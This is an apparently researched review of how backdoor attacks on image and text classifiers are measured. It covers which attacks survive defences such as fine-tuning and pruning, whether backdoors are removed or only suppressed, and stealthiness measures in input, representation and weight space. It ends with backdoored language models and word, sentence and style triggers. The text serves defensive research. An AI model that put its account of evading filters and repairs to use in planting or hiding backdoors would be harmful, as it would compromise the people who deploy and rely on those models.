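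Even against the same defences, an attack's survival depends on the network and dataset. He and colleagues tested the same attacks on a second network, VGG16, where Spectral Signature lowered Adap-Patch's ASR from 93.1% to 49.1%, compared with a fall from 97.5% to 93.1% on ResNet18. Adap-Patch was designed to evade Spectral Signature and Activation Clustering, but on CIFAR-100 with ResNet18 they reduced its ASR to 9.5% and 13.5% respectively, possibly because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the poisoned samples would make up a sixth of the images with the target label, compared with a fiftieth on CIFAR-10.

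Which attack survives a defence better can depend on the dataset. STRIP lowered the plain patch attack's success rate to 0.4% on CIFAR-10, but only from 82.8% to 72.3% on CIFAR-100. Under STRIP, Adap-Patch looks better hidden than the patch attack on CIFAR-10 but slightly worse on CIFAR-100, where its success rate was 67.8%.

Raising the poisoning rate can make an attack survive a defence better or worse. When Wu and colleagues applied filters to the training data, the ASR after the defence mostly rose with the poisoning rate, because a filter that misses a given share of the poisoned samples leaves more behind when there are more to start with. After fine-tuning and similar repairs, the ASR first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. To find out why, they examined one clean-label attack. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the clean images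 used for fine-tuning correctly, so further training on them hardly changed it. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the network enough to disturb the backdoor.

Xu, Xu and Zhu got very different results from two set-ups. Fine-tuning left the patch attack with an ASR of 1.5% in BackdoorBench's standard set-up and 37% in their own, which used a slightly different network and half the poisoning rate. They rightly decline to compare the two levels directly, but anyone who reads such figures in separate papers is likely to compare them.

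Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks, four network designs and three datasets, and found that the effectiveness of defences varied substantially with the set-up. In the 183 papers they surveyed, over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on the much larger ImageNet-1K. Almost none of the defences had been tested against an attacker who knew about them in advance. Without such a test, survival figures cover only attacks that were not designed to evade the defence in question, so they are weak evidence of how well an attacker could hide if they tried.

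### Clean accuracy and the defender's budget

Zhao and colleagues count an attack as having survived if the backdoor still works after the defence, or if the defence has lowered clean accuracy so far that the network is unusable. They reason that the defender has lost either way. Across eight attacks and eight defences, Venom raised average survivability from 39.1% to 62.5%.

This definition counts the network that outputs "cat" for every input as a success for the attacker, whereas judging it only by its ASR of zero would count it as a success for the defence. Zhao and colleagues have a point, since a repair has not helped an owner who must then discard the network. But the definition combines two different harms, because an owner who discards a ruined network loses its use but is no longer running a network that the attacker can control.

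It also attributes to the attack any damage that the defence would have done anyway. To measure that damage, Xu, Xu and Zhu ran the same defences on backdoored networks and on "twins", which they trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor. In BackdoorBench's patch-attack setting, seven of eight defences lowered the twins' clean accuracy by 0.1 to 5.7 percentage points on average. The eighth, Anti-Backdoor Learning, lowered it by 33 points, presumably because it unlearned images that were nearly all clean.

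For a defence called SAU, the backdoored networks lost 1.4 points of clean accuracy and the twins lost 2.7, so the loss on the backdoored networks is not evidence that the backdoor was hard to remove. Xu, Xu and Zhu don't simply subtract one figure from the other, because the backdoored networks started with lower clean accuracy than the twins. There is no agreed way to tell how much of the difference in losses comes from removing the backdoor rather than from the unequal start.

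Some defences appear to improve accuracy, at least in BackdoorBench, because of how it trains the networks for the WaNet, BppAttack and Input-Aware attacks. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights, which improves accuracy. For these three attacks, BackdoorBench schedules the first reduction after 100 passes through the data but stops training at 100 passes. A defence that fine-tunes the network then makes up for some of the unfinished training.

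Xu, Xu and Zhu confirmed this by changing only the schedule. Three related defences (fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD) raised the twins' accuracy by an average of 1.8 points with the original schedule for WaNet, but lowered it by 0.8 points with the usual schedule. In the patch-attack setting, swapping the schedules turned a loss of 0.5 points into a gain of 2.1.

DER counts such gains as zero, which hides them. Of the 48 defence papers that Xu, Xu and Zhu read in full, two used these results to claim no loss in accuracy. The ranking of defences against a single attack is hardly affected, because they all start from the same network. But claims about stealthiness compare attacks, and each attack starts from a different network.

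The training schedule also affected whether the backdoor survived. When training ended with the usual small adjustments, the same three defences lowered the patch attack's ASR to 5% or less in all 33 tests. Without those adjustments, they did so in only 15. The second result alone might make the attack seem resilient, when it survived because training was unfinished.

Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how much accuracy the defender will give up and how much clean data and computing time they have. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) stops pruning once clean accuracy has fallen by more than 5%, because further pruning would remove the backdoor only by making the network useless. It limits fine-tuning to five passes through the data, on the grounds that enough fine-tuning amounts to retraining the network and always removes the backdoor. A defender with enough clean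 data and computing time could therefore remove any backdoor of this kind, so claims of survival apply only to defences with limited resources. The amount of clean data also affects how much accuracy the network loses. In Xu, Xu and Zhu's tests on networks without a backdoor, fine-pruning reduced accuracy by 3.8 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.3 points when the defender had all of it.

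Researchers can also make a defence look less harmful to a model than it would be in practice. ANP, a pruning method in BackdoorBench, sets its threshold by checking the ASR on test images, which a real defender couldn't do without the trigger. In the patch-attack setting, the twins lost 2.5 points with that threshold and 6.4 with one that a defender could choose.

### Removed or only suppressed

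An ASR near zero shows that the original trigger no longer works, but the network may still retain some of what it learned about the trigger. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) used a "backdoor existence coefficient" (BEC) to try to measure what is left. It compares the backdoored network, the same network after a defence, and a clean network.

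The first step is to find the neurons in each layer of the backdoored network that react most to the trigger, as measured by trigger-activated change. The next is to show all three networks the same triggered images and calculate how similar those neurons' responses are, on a scale where identical responses score 1. If s is the similarity between the defended and the backdoored network in one layer, and s₀ the similarity between the clean and the backdoored network, the layer's score is

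(s − s₀) / (1 − s₀),

and the BEC is the average over all layers. The clean network has a BEC of 0 and the undefended backdoored network a BEC of 1. If s₀ is 0.3 and s is 0.86 in every layer, the BEC is 0.8, so by this measure most of the backdoor is still there.

Zhu and colleagues calculated the BEC for networks after each of several defences and found that it often stayed high when the ASR had fallen almost to zero. It was especially high for FST, which resets the network's last layer and trains it again. It was lower for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU, which train the network to withstand small disturbances. A plausible reason is that resetting the last layer can cut the link between the trigger and the target class while leaving the earlier layers' response to the trigger in place.

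However, a high BEC may partly reflect the fact that the defended network started out as the backdoored one, while the clean network was trained separately. The defended network may still process ordinary features such as wheels and fur much as the backdoored one does, and the similarity score doesn't separate these features from the trigger. A defender also can't use the BEC as a check, because calculating it requires the trigger, the backdoored network and the clean network.

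Zhu and colleagues then measured whether a slightly altered trigger would still work. Across six defences and seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR after the defence was 17.0% with the original triggers and 93.9% with the altered ones. Researchers have long known that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can also mislead networks that have no backdoor. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same test on clean networks as a control, the ASR was 85.0%, so most of the effect on CIFAR-10 doesn't depend on a leftover backdoor.

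The difference was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, where the altered triggers reached 71.0% on defended networks and 39.8% on clean ones. Averaged over four combinations of network and dataset, the figures were 79.3% and 61.7%. When the attacker could only send images to the network and see its outputs, they were 53.4% and 41.4%. These gaps suggest that some of the attack remains after a repair, and the amount should be measured by the gap rather than the headline ASR.

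Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) used clean networks as a clearer control in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They measured how readily a repaired network relearns its old backdoor when trained on a small number of poisoned samples. Repaired networks regained it quickly, while clean networks hardly learned it under the same conditions. The ASR recovered by an average of about 82 percentage points after ANP and 85 after FST, two of the most effective repairs by the usual standard. They call the protection from such repairs "superficial safety".

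They also tested what they call exact purification, in which a defender who knows the trigger trains the network on triggered images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 and a poisoning rate of 5%, this lowered the average ASR to 1.3%, and it rose only to 2.2% after renewed exposure to poisoned data. So a repair can make a backdoor hard to relearn, but we can't tell from a low ASR alone whether it has done so.

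Min and colleagues explain the difference by how far each repair moves the network's weights from their backdoored state. They mixed the weights of the repaired and backdoored networks in varying proportions and measured the ASR of each mixture. For the ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up somewhat more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, it stayed low until that share reached about 80%. The ordinary repairs seem to end soon after the trigger stops working, while the weights are still close to the backdoored network's. Min and colleagues therefore designed a repair that moves the weights further in the same direction and does not require knowledge of the trigger. In the same CIFAR-10 setting, it left an average ASR of 2.2%, which rose only to 4.6% after the network was exposed to poisoned data again.

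Whether a suppressed backdoor has survived depends on what happens to the network next. If the owner never trains it again and the attacker has only the original trigger, the attack is over, and a drop of nearly 100 points on He and colleagues' measure would be accurate. If the owner later trains the network on new data from the same untrusted source, a suppressed backdoor may come back where a removed one would not. Most evaluations don't distinguish suppression from removal. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), for example, measures removal by ASR, clean accuracy and DER, and reports a DER of 98.4% against Blend on CIFAR-10. All three metrics would be the same whether the defence had removed the backdoor or only suppressed it.

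## How far the measures agree

Tajalli and colleagues tested whether these measures rank attacks in roughly the same order, since if they do, it hardly matters which one a paper uses. They trained ResNet18 on four image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette) with ten attacks. Nine of the attacks ran at two poisoning rates, and DFBA, which poisons no data, ran once per dataset, giving 76 backdoored networks. For each network they calculated up to 16 measures: ten of the change to the image, three of the representations and three of the weights. They call the measured differences "footprints", and a small footprint means the attack is well concealed in that one respect.

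### Comparing ranks instead of values

A total pixel change of 230 and a silhouette score of 0.47 have no common unit, so Tajalli and colleagues compared only the order in which the measures put the networks. They used Spearman's rank correlation. Rank n networks by each of two measures, let d be the difference between a network's two ranks, and (if there are no ties) calculate

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

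The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The next table does this for the ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using the higher poisoning rate where there are two. The first measure is the total change to the image (ℓ1). The second is TUP, introduced by Tajalli and colleagues. It uses TAC, which measures how strongly a channel responds to the trigger, and UCLC, an upper bound on how strongly the channel could respond to any input. For each channel in the last convolutional layer, they divide its TAC in the backdoored network by its TAC in a clean network, then multiply by UCLC. TUP is the average of the results over all channels. DFST, the only attack in the table not described earlier, restyles the whole image.

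| Attack | Change to the image (ℓ1) | Rank | TUP | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 13.2 | 1 | 16.2 | 9 |
| DFBA | 13.5 | 2 | 10.2 | 8 |
| BppAttack | 24.6 | 3 | 21.0 | 10 |
| WaNet | 46.5 | 4 | 9.30 | 7 |
| Adap-Patch | 74.1 | 5 | 8.38 | 6 |
| Grond | 87.6 | 6 | 1.87 | 1 |
| Blend | 230 | 7 | 3.68 | 4 |
| Adap-Blend | 232 | 8 | 3.34 | 3 |
| DFST | 487 | 9 | 3.70 | 5 |
| Narcissus | 542 | 10 | 2.15 | 2 |

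The squared rank differences add up to 298, so ρ is 1 − 1,788/990, or −0.81. The attacks that change the image least tend to have the largest TUP.

The way TUP is calculated may partly explain this. A large change to the image also affects the channels of a clean network, which increases the number TUP divides by. But TAC, which omits the division, still has a correlation of −0.47 with ℓ1 for the same ten attacks, so the division can't be the whole explanation.

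### Agreement within and between the three spaces

Tajalli and colleagues calculated such correlations for every pair of measures and averaged them by which spaces the measures examine. The first column of figures below comes from ranking the networks within each dataset, and the second from ranking all 76 together. The intervals are for the second column.

| Measures compared | Within datasets | All together | 95% interval |
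|---|---|---|---|
| Input and input | +0.69 | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Representation and representation | +0.61 | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Weights and weights | +0.50 | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Input and representation | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input and weights | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Representation and weights | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

Measures of the same space agree moderately well, but measures of the image are almost unrelated to measures of the representations or the weights. Agreement is 0.50 higher within a space than between spaces, averaged over the three kinds of pairing, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.62.

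The intervals are wide because there are only ten attacks. Two networks with the same attack share a trigger and much else, so they aren't independent evidence. Tajalli and colleagues therefore calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing ten whole attacks at random, with replacement, and recalculating the averages.

The interval for input and weights includes zero. The data support the claim that a faint trigger is no evidence of normal-looking weights. The study's title, *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, suggests a stronger claim, that a faint trigger comes with a conspicuous backdoor inside the network, which the data support less firmly.

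Some of the agreement between measures in the same space arises because one is calculated from another. PSNR, an image measure, is calculated from the mean squared error, and TUP includes both TAC and UCLC. When Tajalli and colleagues left out three such derived measures, the gap shrank from 0.50 to 0.35, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.52. TAC and UCLC both measure the weights, but their correlation across all datasets was only 0.05, so neither can replace the other.

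Noise also weakens agreement, because a measure that varies between training runs can't correlate strongly with other measures. Tajalli and colleagues trained networks with the patch attack, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack five times each. The silhouette score typically varied by about 3% between runs, and TAC and UCLC by about 17%. UCLC's ranking of the four attacks in one run did not predict its ranking in the next. Some of the disagreement about weights may therefore be measurement error rather than evidence that the measures capture different things.

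### A different winner in each space

Tajalli and colleagues compared attacks within a space by converting each measurement into its relative position among all the networks trained on the same dataset, from 0 for the smallest footprint to 1 for the largest. They averaged these positions for each attack. Here are the results for five of the ten attacks.

| Attack | Input | Representation | Weights |
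|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | **0.15** | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | **0.23** | 0.52 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | **0.19** |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The bold figures are the smallest in each space. BppAttack changes the image least, Adap-Patch separates least in representation space, and Grond leaves the smallest traces in the weights. These are largely the properties their designers optimised for. Grond is the most balanced across the three spaces, but its changes to the image are close to the middle of the range.

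An average position hides differences between measures. DFBA puts its backdoor in a single channel per layer. On CIFAR-10 its highest TAC is 413, while no other attack exceeds 15. But its TUP is lower than the patch attack's, because TUP averages over the whole layer, and a value of 1,000 in one of 512 channels would add only about 2 to that average.

How separable an attack appears in representation space also depends on which samples the evaluator measures. The silhouette score in this study compares clean images with the poisoned training images, which favours clean-label attacks such as Narcissus. At a poisoning rate of 0.3% on CIFAR-10, Narcissus scored −0.007 and Adap-Patch 0.05, which makes Narcissus appear better hidden. On DSWD, which uses triggered test images instead, the two were almost equal, at 1.90 and 1.91.

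### Small footprints from failed attacks

At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Adap-Patch had an ASR of 92.2% on CIFAR-10, 2.98% on CIFAR-100 and less than 1% on the other two datasets. The CIFAR-100 network also had the smallest TAC of all the networks, but it had never learned the backdoor. A higher poisoning rate doesn't necessarily raise the ASR. At 5%, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was only 30.1%, possibly because Adap-Patch also adds correctly labelled images with the trigger.

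Failed attacks can distort the correlations as well as the rankings. A network that hasn't learned the backdoor tends to show little trace of it in either its representations or its weights, so the two kinds of measure will agree about that network even if neither measures concealment. The image measures don't have this problem, because the trigger changes the picture by the same amount whether or not the attack works.

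Tajalli and colleagues repeated the analysis without the weaker attacks. Of the 76 networks, 61 had an attack success rate of at least 60%, and 51 had a rate of at least 80%. With the 60% threshold, the correlation between representation and weight measures fell from 0.35 to 0.29, so failed attacks account for only a little of that correlation. The negative correlation between image and weight measures strengthened from −0.24 to −0.32.

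The same three attacks still ranked first in their spaces, but the evidence was thin. Of Adap-Patch's eight networks, two met the 60% threshold and one met the 80% threshold. For Grond, five networks met the 60% threshold and one met the 80% threshold. Tajalli and colleagues then trained each of the two set-ups that met the 80% threshold 14 more times, with three different target classes, and compared them with 28 networks that carried the patch attack, Blend, WaNet or BppAttack. In every run, Adap-Patch had a lower silhouette score than all 28, and Grond had a lower UCLC and TUP. On DSWD and TAC, however, both attacks overlapped with the others. The comparison also left out Narcissus, the closest rival in the example above.

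A cut-off can't remove the confound completely, since an attack that works 65% of the time may still leave smaller traces than one that always works. Tajalli and colleagues also plotted ASR against footprint. BppAttack and DFBA changed the image only slightly and still had an ASR near 100%. In the other two spaces, the attacks with the smallest footprints were weaker. The network with the smallest footprint in representation space, backdoored with Adap-Patch on Tiny-ImageNet, had an ASR of 41.6%.

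### Poisoned samples that split by class

The second new measure in the study is the class-specific Davies–Bouldin index (CDBI). It deals with poisoned samples that form several groups instead of one. For each original class p, such as trucks, it compares the poisoned samples from that class with the clean samples of the target class t:

(S_t + S_p) / M,

where S_t and S_p are the average distances of the two sets of samples from their own centres, and M is the distance between the centres. CDBI is the average over all original classes. A high value means that the groups are wide compared with the gap between them, so they overlap and the attack is well hidden.

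The disc model shows why this can matter. If 100 poisoned samples form a tight cluster 3 units from the centre of the frogs' disc, which has radius 1, their average silhouette score is close to 1, which correctly indicates a separate group. If the 50 patched trucks among them are instead 3 units to the left of the centre and the 50 patched ships 3 units to the right, the score drops to about 0.01, although both clusters are as far outside the disc as before. The score drops because each poisoned sample is now close to half of the others and 6 units from the rest, and the average of 3 units is about the same as its distance from the frogs. CDBI is about 0.67/3, or 0.22, in both cases.

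WaNet's poisoned samples split by original class. Among the nine attacks with poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 at the higher poisoning rate, WaNet ranks third for concealment by silhouette score but only seventh by CDBI, close behind DFST and just ahead of BppAttack. Tajalli and colleagues warn that the silhouette score can penalise an attack whose poisoned samples split up. Here it seems to have done the opposite and made WaNet look better hidden.

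Such cases are uncommon. Across all the networks, CDBI and the silhouette score had a rank correlation of 0.89. CDBI has a weakness too, because it does not account for density. For example, the conspicuous dense cluster near the centre of the frogs would get an excellent CDBI of about 6.8.

### Distances on a map

Tajalli and colleagues calculate both the silhouette score and CDBI after using t-SNE to compress each representation from 512 numbers to two. This popular method for plotting complicated data is designed to keep close neighbours close, but it doesn't preserve distances, which both measures depend on.

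*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that t-SNE maps can badly exaggerate how separate clusters are. t-SNE converts the distance d between two samples into a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), then scales each sample's weights to add up to 1. If every squared distance grows by the same amount, all the weights shrink by the same factor and the scaling cancels the change, so the map stays the same.

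If the distance between two samples is 1 within a group and 10 between groups, the silhouette score is 0.9. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to about 100.0 and 100.5 and lowers the score to 0.005, but a t-SNE map would still show the same two groups. Bergam and colleagues prove that a perfectly clustered t-SNE map can come from data with almost no separation. They also prove that a t-SNE map can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, so a defender who relies on it could miss outliers.

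This result shows what can happen, but doesn't establish that it happens in backdoored networks. Tajalli and colleagues checked their own case by recalculating CDBI for 54 networks, with and without t-SNE. The rankings from the t-SNE map and from the full 512 numbers correlated at 0.84 on Imagenette, but at only 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on CIFAR-100. Repeating t-SNE with different random seeds hardly changed the rankings, so the map is consistent but not very faithful to the full data. Adap-Patch's clear lead in the repeated runs was on the two measures that use the map.

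### Other networks

Tajalli and colleagues repeated part of the study on CIFAR-10 with two other networks. One was VGG16, which is convolutional, like ResNet18. When eight attacks were ranked by their traces in representation space, the rankings on these two networks had a correlation of 0.85. Results on the other network, a transformer called ViT-Small, agreed much less well with those on ResNet18. But on ViT-Small, WaNet's ASR was only 22.1% and BppAttack's only 3.5%, so failed attacks may explain much of the difference.

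The weight measures can hardly be compared across architectures, because VGG16 has results for only three attacks and ViT-Small has none. The disagreement between image and weight measures is therefore a finding about one convolutional network design, and it may or may not hold for transformers.

### Comparison with ten defences

If a footprint matters in practice, a defence that looks for it should work better against attacks that leave a larger one. Tajalli and colleagues tested this with ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Three, including Neural Cleanse, try to reconstruct the trigger; four, including SPECTRE and STRIP, look for poisoned or triggered images; and three, including CLP, repair the network.

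Comparing footprints directly with defence results would be misleading, because some datasets are harder to defend and weak attacks have less to lose. The researchers therefore predicted every footprint and defence result from the dataset and the initial ASR, then ranked the networks by the differences between the actual and predicted values. For example, if an attack with a given initial ASR typically keeps 40% after a repair on CIFAR-10, one that keeps 70% counts as 30 points better than expected. The rankings are used to test whether such attacks also have smaller footprints than expected.

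The measures associated with a defence's results mostly matched how that defence works. Results for trigger reconstruction were associated with the image measures, results for detectors with the representation measures, and results for repairs with the weight measures. No measure predicted how an attack would fare against all ten defences. This fits the results for Adap-Patch, which survives filters that look for unusual representations but not Neural Cleanse. The evidence is suggestive at best, since 16 measures and ten defences give up to 160 pairs, and with only ten attacks some pairs will appear associated by chance.

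Tajalli and colleagues reject defining stealthiness as evading defences. One reason is that defences are incomplete and keep changing, so an attack that evades today's may leave a trace that a later one will find. A defence can also fail for reasons unrelated to concealment, such as a badly chosen threshold, or appear to succeed because the attack was weak. Defences also need access to different things, from the full training set to only the trained network, so there is no single test for an attack to pass.

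These are good reasons not to treat evasion as the definition, but most of them also apply to footprints. The list of measures is also incomplete, and Tajalli and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could optimise against any fixed set. Defenders can't calculate most of the footprint measures, so a large footprint may be of no use to them. Evasion has an advantage here, because only a test with an actual defence can show whether someone can exploit the footprint. Tajalli and colleagues use defences as an outside check, and ask that papers claiming broad stealthiness report at least one measure from each space.

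### Triggered images where clean ones are rare

A theory from 2026 appears to go further and imply that two senses of "stealthy" conflict. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, describe an attack that gives each image its own faint trigger. They argue that a backdoor works best if the triggered images fall where clean images are rare. A defender who fine-tunes the network on clean images then has few examples close to the backdoor and can't easily overwrite it. But samples in such a region seem easy to pick out. If so, the placement that helps the attack survive repairs would also make its samples easier to separate.

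Let p(x) be the density of clean images at x, q(x) the density of triggered images, and a the poisoning rate. If x is an image that clean data would never lead anyone to label "frog", an ideal classifier trained on the poisoned data gives "frog" the probability

a·q(x) / ((1 − a)·p(x) + a·q(x)).

Suppose a is 1%. The probability is then 1% where clean and triggered images are equally dense, and the backdoor fails. It rises to 10/10.99, or 91%, where triggered images are 1,000 times as dense.

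For an observer who knows both densities, the same expression is also the probability that the image at x is poisoned. In this theory, then, a backdoor of this kind works only as well as this observer could detect it. Real defenders don't know q, so they can't compute this probability to detect poisoned images.

The meaning of x also matters. The DSA paper's introduction describes placing samples in the model's "learned representation space", but its definitions and density estimates use the images themselves, as lists of pixel values. Separation in pixel space doesn't imply separation in representation space. If two groups of representations differ, the images behind them must differ too, but a network can map very different images to almost the same representation. He and colleagues found no obvious relationship between distances in pixel space and distances in representation space.

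Wang, Li and Wong report no silhouette scores and no tests with Spectral Signature, Activation Clustering or SPECTRE, but they did test some other defences. STRIP could not distinguish the triggered images from clean ones, and Neural Cleanse did not flag the backdoored networks on any of three datasets. SampDetox, which tries to neutralise poisoned samples before training, lowered DSA's ASR to 17.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.6% for the next-best attack.

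The evidence for survival is much stronger. FST, the repair that resets the last layer and pushes it away from its old weights, left DSA with an ASR of 60% to 88% on CIFAR-10, depending on the poisoning rate. The highest ASR among six other attacks was 13.8%. On Tiny-ImageNet, DSA's ASR was 32% to 56%. But on traffic signs at a poisoning rate of 5%, ISSBA survived two simpler kinds of fine-tuning better than DSA.

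In pruning tests on CIFAR-10, DSA kept working until the defender removed nearly all 512 filters, and RNP found almost nothing to prune. By these tests, the attack is very hard to remove, however separable its samples are in representation space.

### What happens when density is measured in representation space

An earlier theory, in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023), applies to both images and their representations. The paper proves that, for a trigger of fixed size and classes with a Gaussian distribution, the attack works best if the trigger shifts samples in the direction in which clean data vary least. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small shift in that direction is enough, which may be why invisible triggers can work.

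If x is a representation, this describes poison in a narrow direction, which Spectral Signature can miss and SPECTRE is designed to find. So low density in representation space can make poison easy to detect for a defender with the right filter. But attackers who only supply data choose the shift in pixels, and training determines the resulting shift in representation space.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, measured sparseness directly in the representations of CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. They scored each image by its distance to roughly its 16th-nearest neighbour in a random batch. Poisoned images lay in much sparser regions than clean ones. With ResNet-50 as the image network, this distance separated the two with an AUC of at least 0.967 for all ten attacks tested. With a transformer,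 the AUC ranged from 0.69 to over 0.99.

This is partly because the poisoned images were so rare, at most 0.1% of the data, that a batch seldom contained many of them. When Huang and colleagues increased the poisoning rate, the distances for poisoned images fell sharply. These attacks were easy to detect because their poisoned images had sparse surroundings in representation space. However, none of the attacks was DSA, and Huang and colleagues didn't test whether attacks with sparser surroundings survived repairs better.

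*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023), which introduced FST, suggests instead that the backdoors that survive are the ones that are harder to separate. In its experiments, plain fine-tuning removed most attacks at poisoning rates of 10% or more but failed at low rates. At 1%, it left the patch attack with an ASR of 99.8%. The paper's explanation is that at high rates the triggered samples form a separate group that is easy to detach from the target class, while at low rates they overlap with clean samples.

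Their evidence for the mixing comes from t-SNE maps, which may mislead. An experiment supports their account indirectly. When they reset the last layer and retrained only the feature extractor, which forces the representations to change, the average attack success rate across four attacks at low poisoning rates fell to 15.1%, compared with 74.4% after plain fine-tuning.

There is a similar hint in the tests of DSA. One of the repairs gives the network a new last layer and trains it on clean images alone. DSA's ASR on CIFAR-10 was still above 99.9% afterwards. A last layer trained without triggers would presumably label triggered images "frog" only if their representations shared features with those of real frogs. The triggered images could still form their own group on the frog side of the boundary, so this doesn't show that they are mixed in with the real frogs.

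DSA's trigger design also favours changes that make a separate, clean classifier label the image as the target class. If the triggered images already look somewhat like frogs to a clean network, there is no reason to expect fine-tuning on clean images to correct that, and low density may have little to do with the attack's survival. The attack survived less well as the clean classifier got weaker, with its ASR after FST falling from 87.1% with the strongest of five classifiers to 43.9% with the weakest. Wang, Li and Wong don't report a control for how often their triggers fool an unpoisoned network. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, this effect accounted for most of the apparent survival.

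## Language models: surviving training while showing in the activations

The tests of DSA leave open whether a backdoor can survive repairs and still be easy to separate in representation space. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have tested both properties on the same backdoored language models. These models write text instead of choosing a class, so the attacker's target is a behaviour rather than a label like "frog". The attacker may want insecure code, an insult or a reply in German. The ASR is then the share of triggered prompts that produce this behaviour. The trigger is also text, and an attacker can't fade a word to 10% strength the way Blend fades a picture.

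### Triggers made of words

Early measures of stealthiness for text were designed for classifiers, which still have labels. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Some attacks use a rare string such as "cf" as the trigger, while others use a whole sentence, in this case one about watching the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend.

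A defender can find the rare string by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly. If the model gives the m words of a text the probabilities p₁, …, p_m, each based on the words before it, the perplexity is

(p₁ · p₂ · … · p_m)^(−1/m).

If a language model assigns each of ten words a probability of 0.1, the text has a perplexity of 10. Inserting "cf", a word to which the model assigns a probability of one in a million, raises the perplexity to 28.5 if the other probabilities stay the same. Deleting "cf" brings it back to 10, whereas deleting an ordinary word makes little difference.

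Yang and colleagues propose the detection success rate (DSR), the share of poisoned texts in which a perplexity-based defence catches the trigger. The defender deletes each word in turn, recalculates the perplexity and flags the 10% of words whose deletion gives the lowest perplexity. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, the DSR was 99.96% for rare-word triggers and 0.04% for the sentence trigger.

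The second figure is so low partly because of the scoring. The defender flags a tenth of the words in every text, clean or poisoned, and a sentence counts as detected only if the defender flags more than half of its words. The cinema sentence has 14 words, so the defender must flag eight, which is impossible in a text of fewer than about 80 words. The DSR also has no matching false-alarm rate. Because the method flags words in clean texts too, it can show that a trigger looks odder than the surrounding words, but not which texts are poisoned.

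Sentence triggers have a different weakness, which is that ordinary users can set them off by accident. Yang and colleagues measure this with the false triggered rate (FTR). For a phrase S that is only part of the trigger,

FTR(S) = Pr[F(x + S) = t],

where x is a text whose true label is not the target t, and x + S is the same text with the phrase inserted. The FTR of the whole trigger is the average over the parts of it that people might plausibly write.

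The full cinema sentence had an ASR of 96.0%. The phrase "I have watched this movie with my friends" alone produced the target label 94.4% of the time, and two other parts of the sentence did so 92.7% and 39.6% of the time. These three average about 76%, while the five parts that Yang and colleagues used for their official figure average 63.9%, so the FTR depends a good deal on which parts the evaluator picks. The problem was not visible in clean accuracy, which was 93.4% with the backdoor and 93.5% without, presumably because few test reviews contain such phrases. But a user whose review contains one gets a wrong result, and enough complaints could expose the backdoor.

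Yang and colleagues also designed an attack that needs several words to appear together. On IMDB it had a DSR of 1.0% and an FTR of 8.4%. That FTR is close to the minimum, since a clean model gave the target label to about 6% of the same reviews with the phrases inserted. However, the attack was less durable than the sentence attack in one of three tests. After further training on clean reviews, its ASR fell to 40.2%, while the sentence attack's was still 96.0%.

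### Fluency, grammar and meaning

An attacker can use a word or a sentence as the trigger, or rewrite the whole text with a certain sentence structure or in a certain style. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022), Cui, Yuan and colleagues therefore measured how much a trigger changes a text's perplexity, number of grammar errors and meaning. For meaning, they used a separate model that scores how similar two texts are, where identical texts score 100.

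The table shows their results for short film reviews. The ONION filter removes words that raise the perplexity. The CUBE filter trains a model on the poisoned data, clusters the representations and keeps only the largest cluster for each label. For the last column, the researchers removed every poisoned sample themselves before training.

| Trigger | Perplexity | Grammar errors | Similarity | ASR, no defence | ASR, ONION | ASR, CUBE | ASR, all poison removed |
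|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | +413 | +0.74 | 93.0 | 100% | 29.9% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| Added sentence | −142 | +0.04 | 83.8 | 100% | 49.8% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence structure | −167 | +0.71 | 66.5 | 86.1% | 89.3% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Writing style | +228 | −2.61 | 59.4 | 77.3% | 83.4% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

Which trigger is best hidden depends on which of the three text measures is used. Rare words preserve the meaning best but damage fluency most. Changing the sentence structure makes the reviews more fluent than the originals, and ONION doesn't reduce this attack's ASR at all, but the rewriting often changes the meaning.

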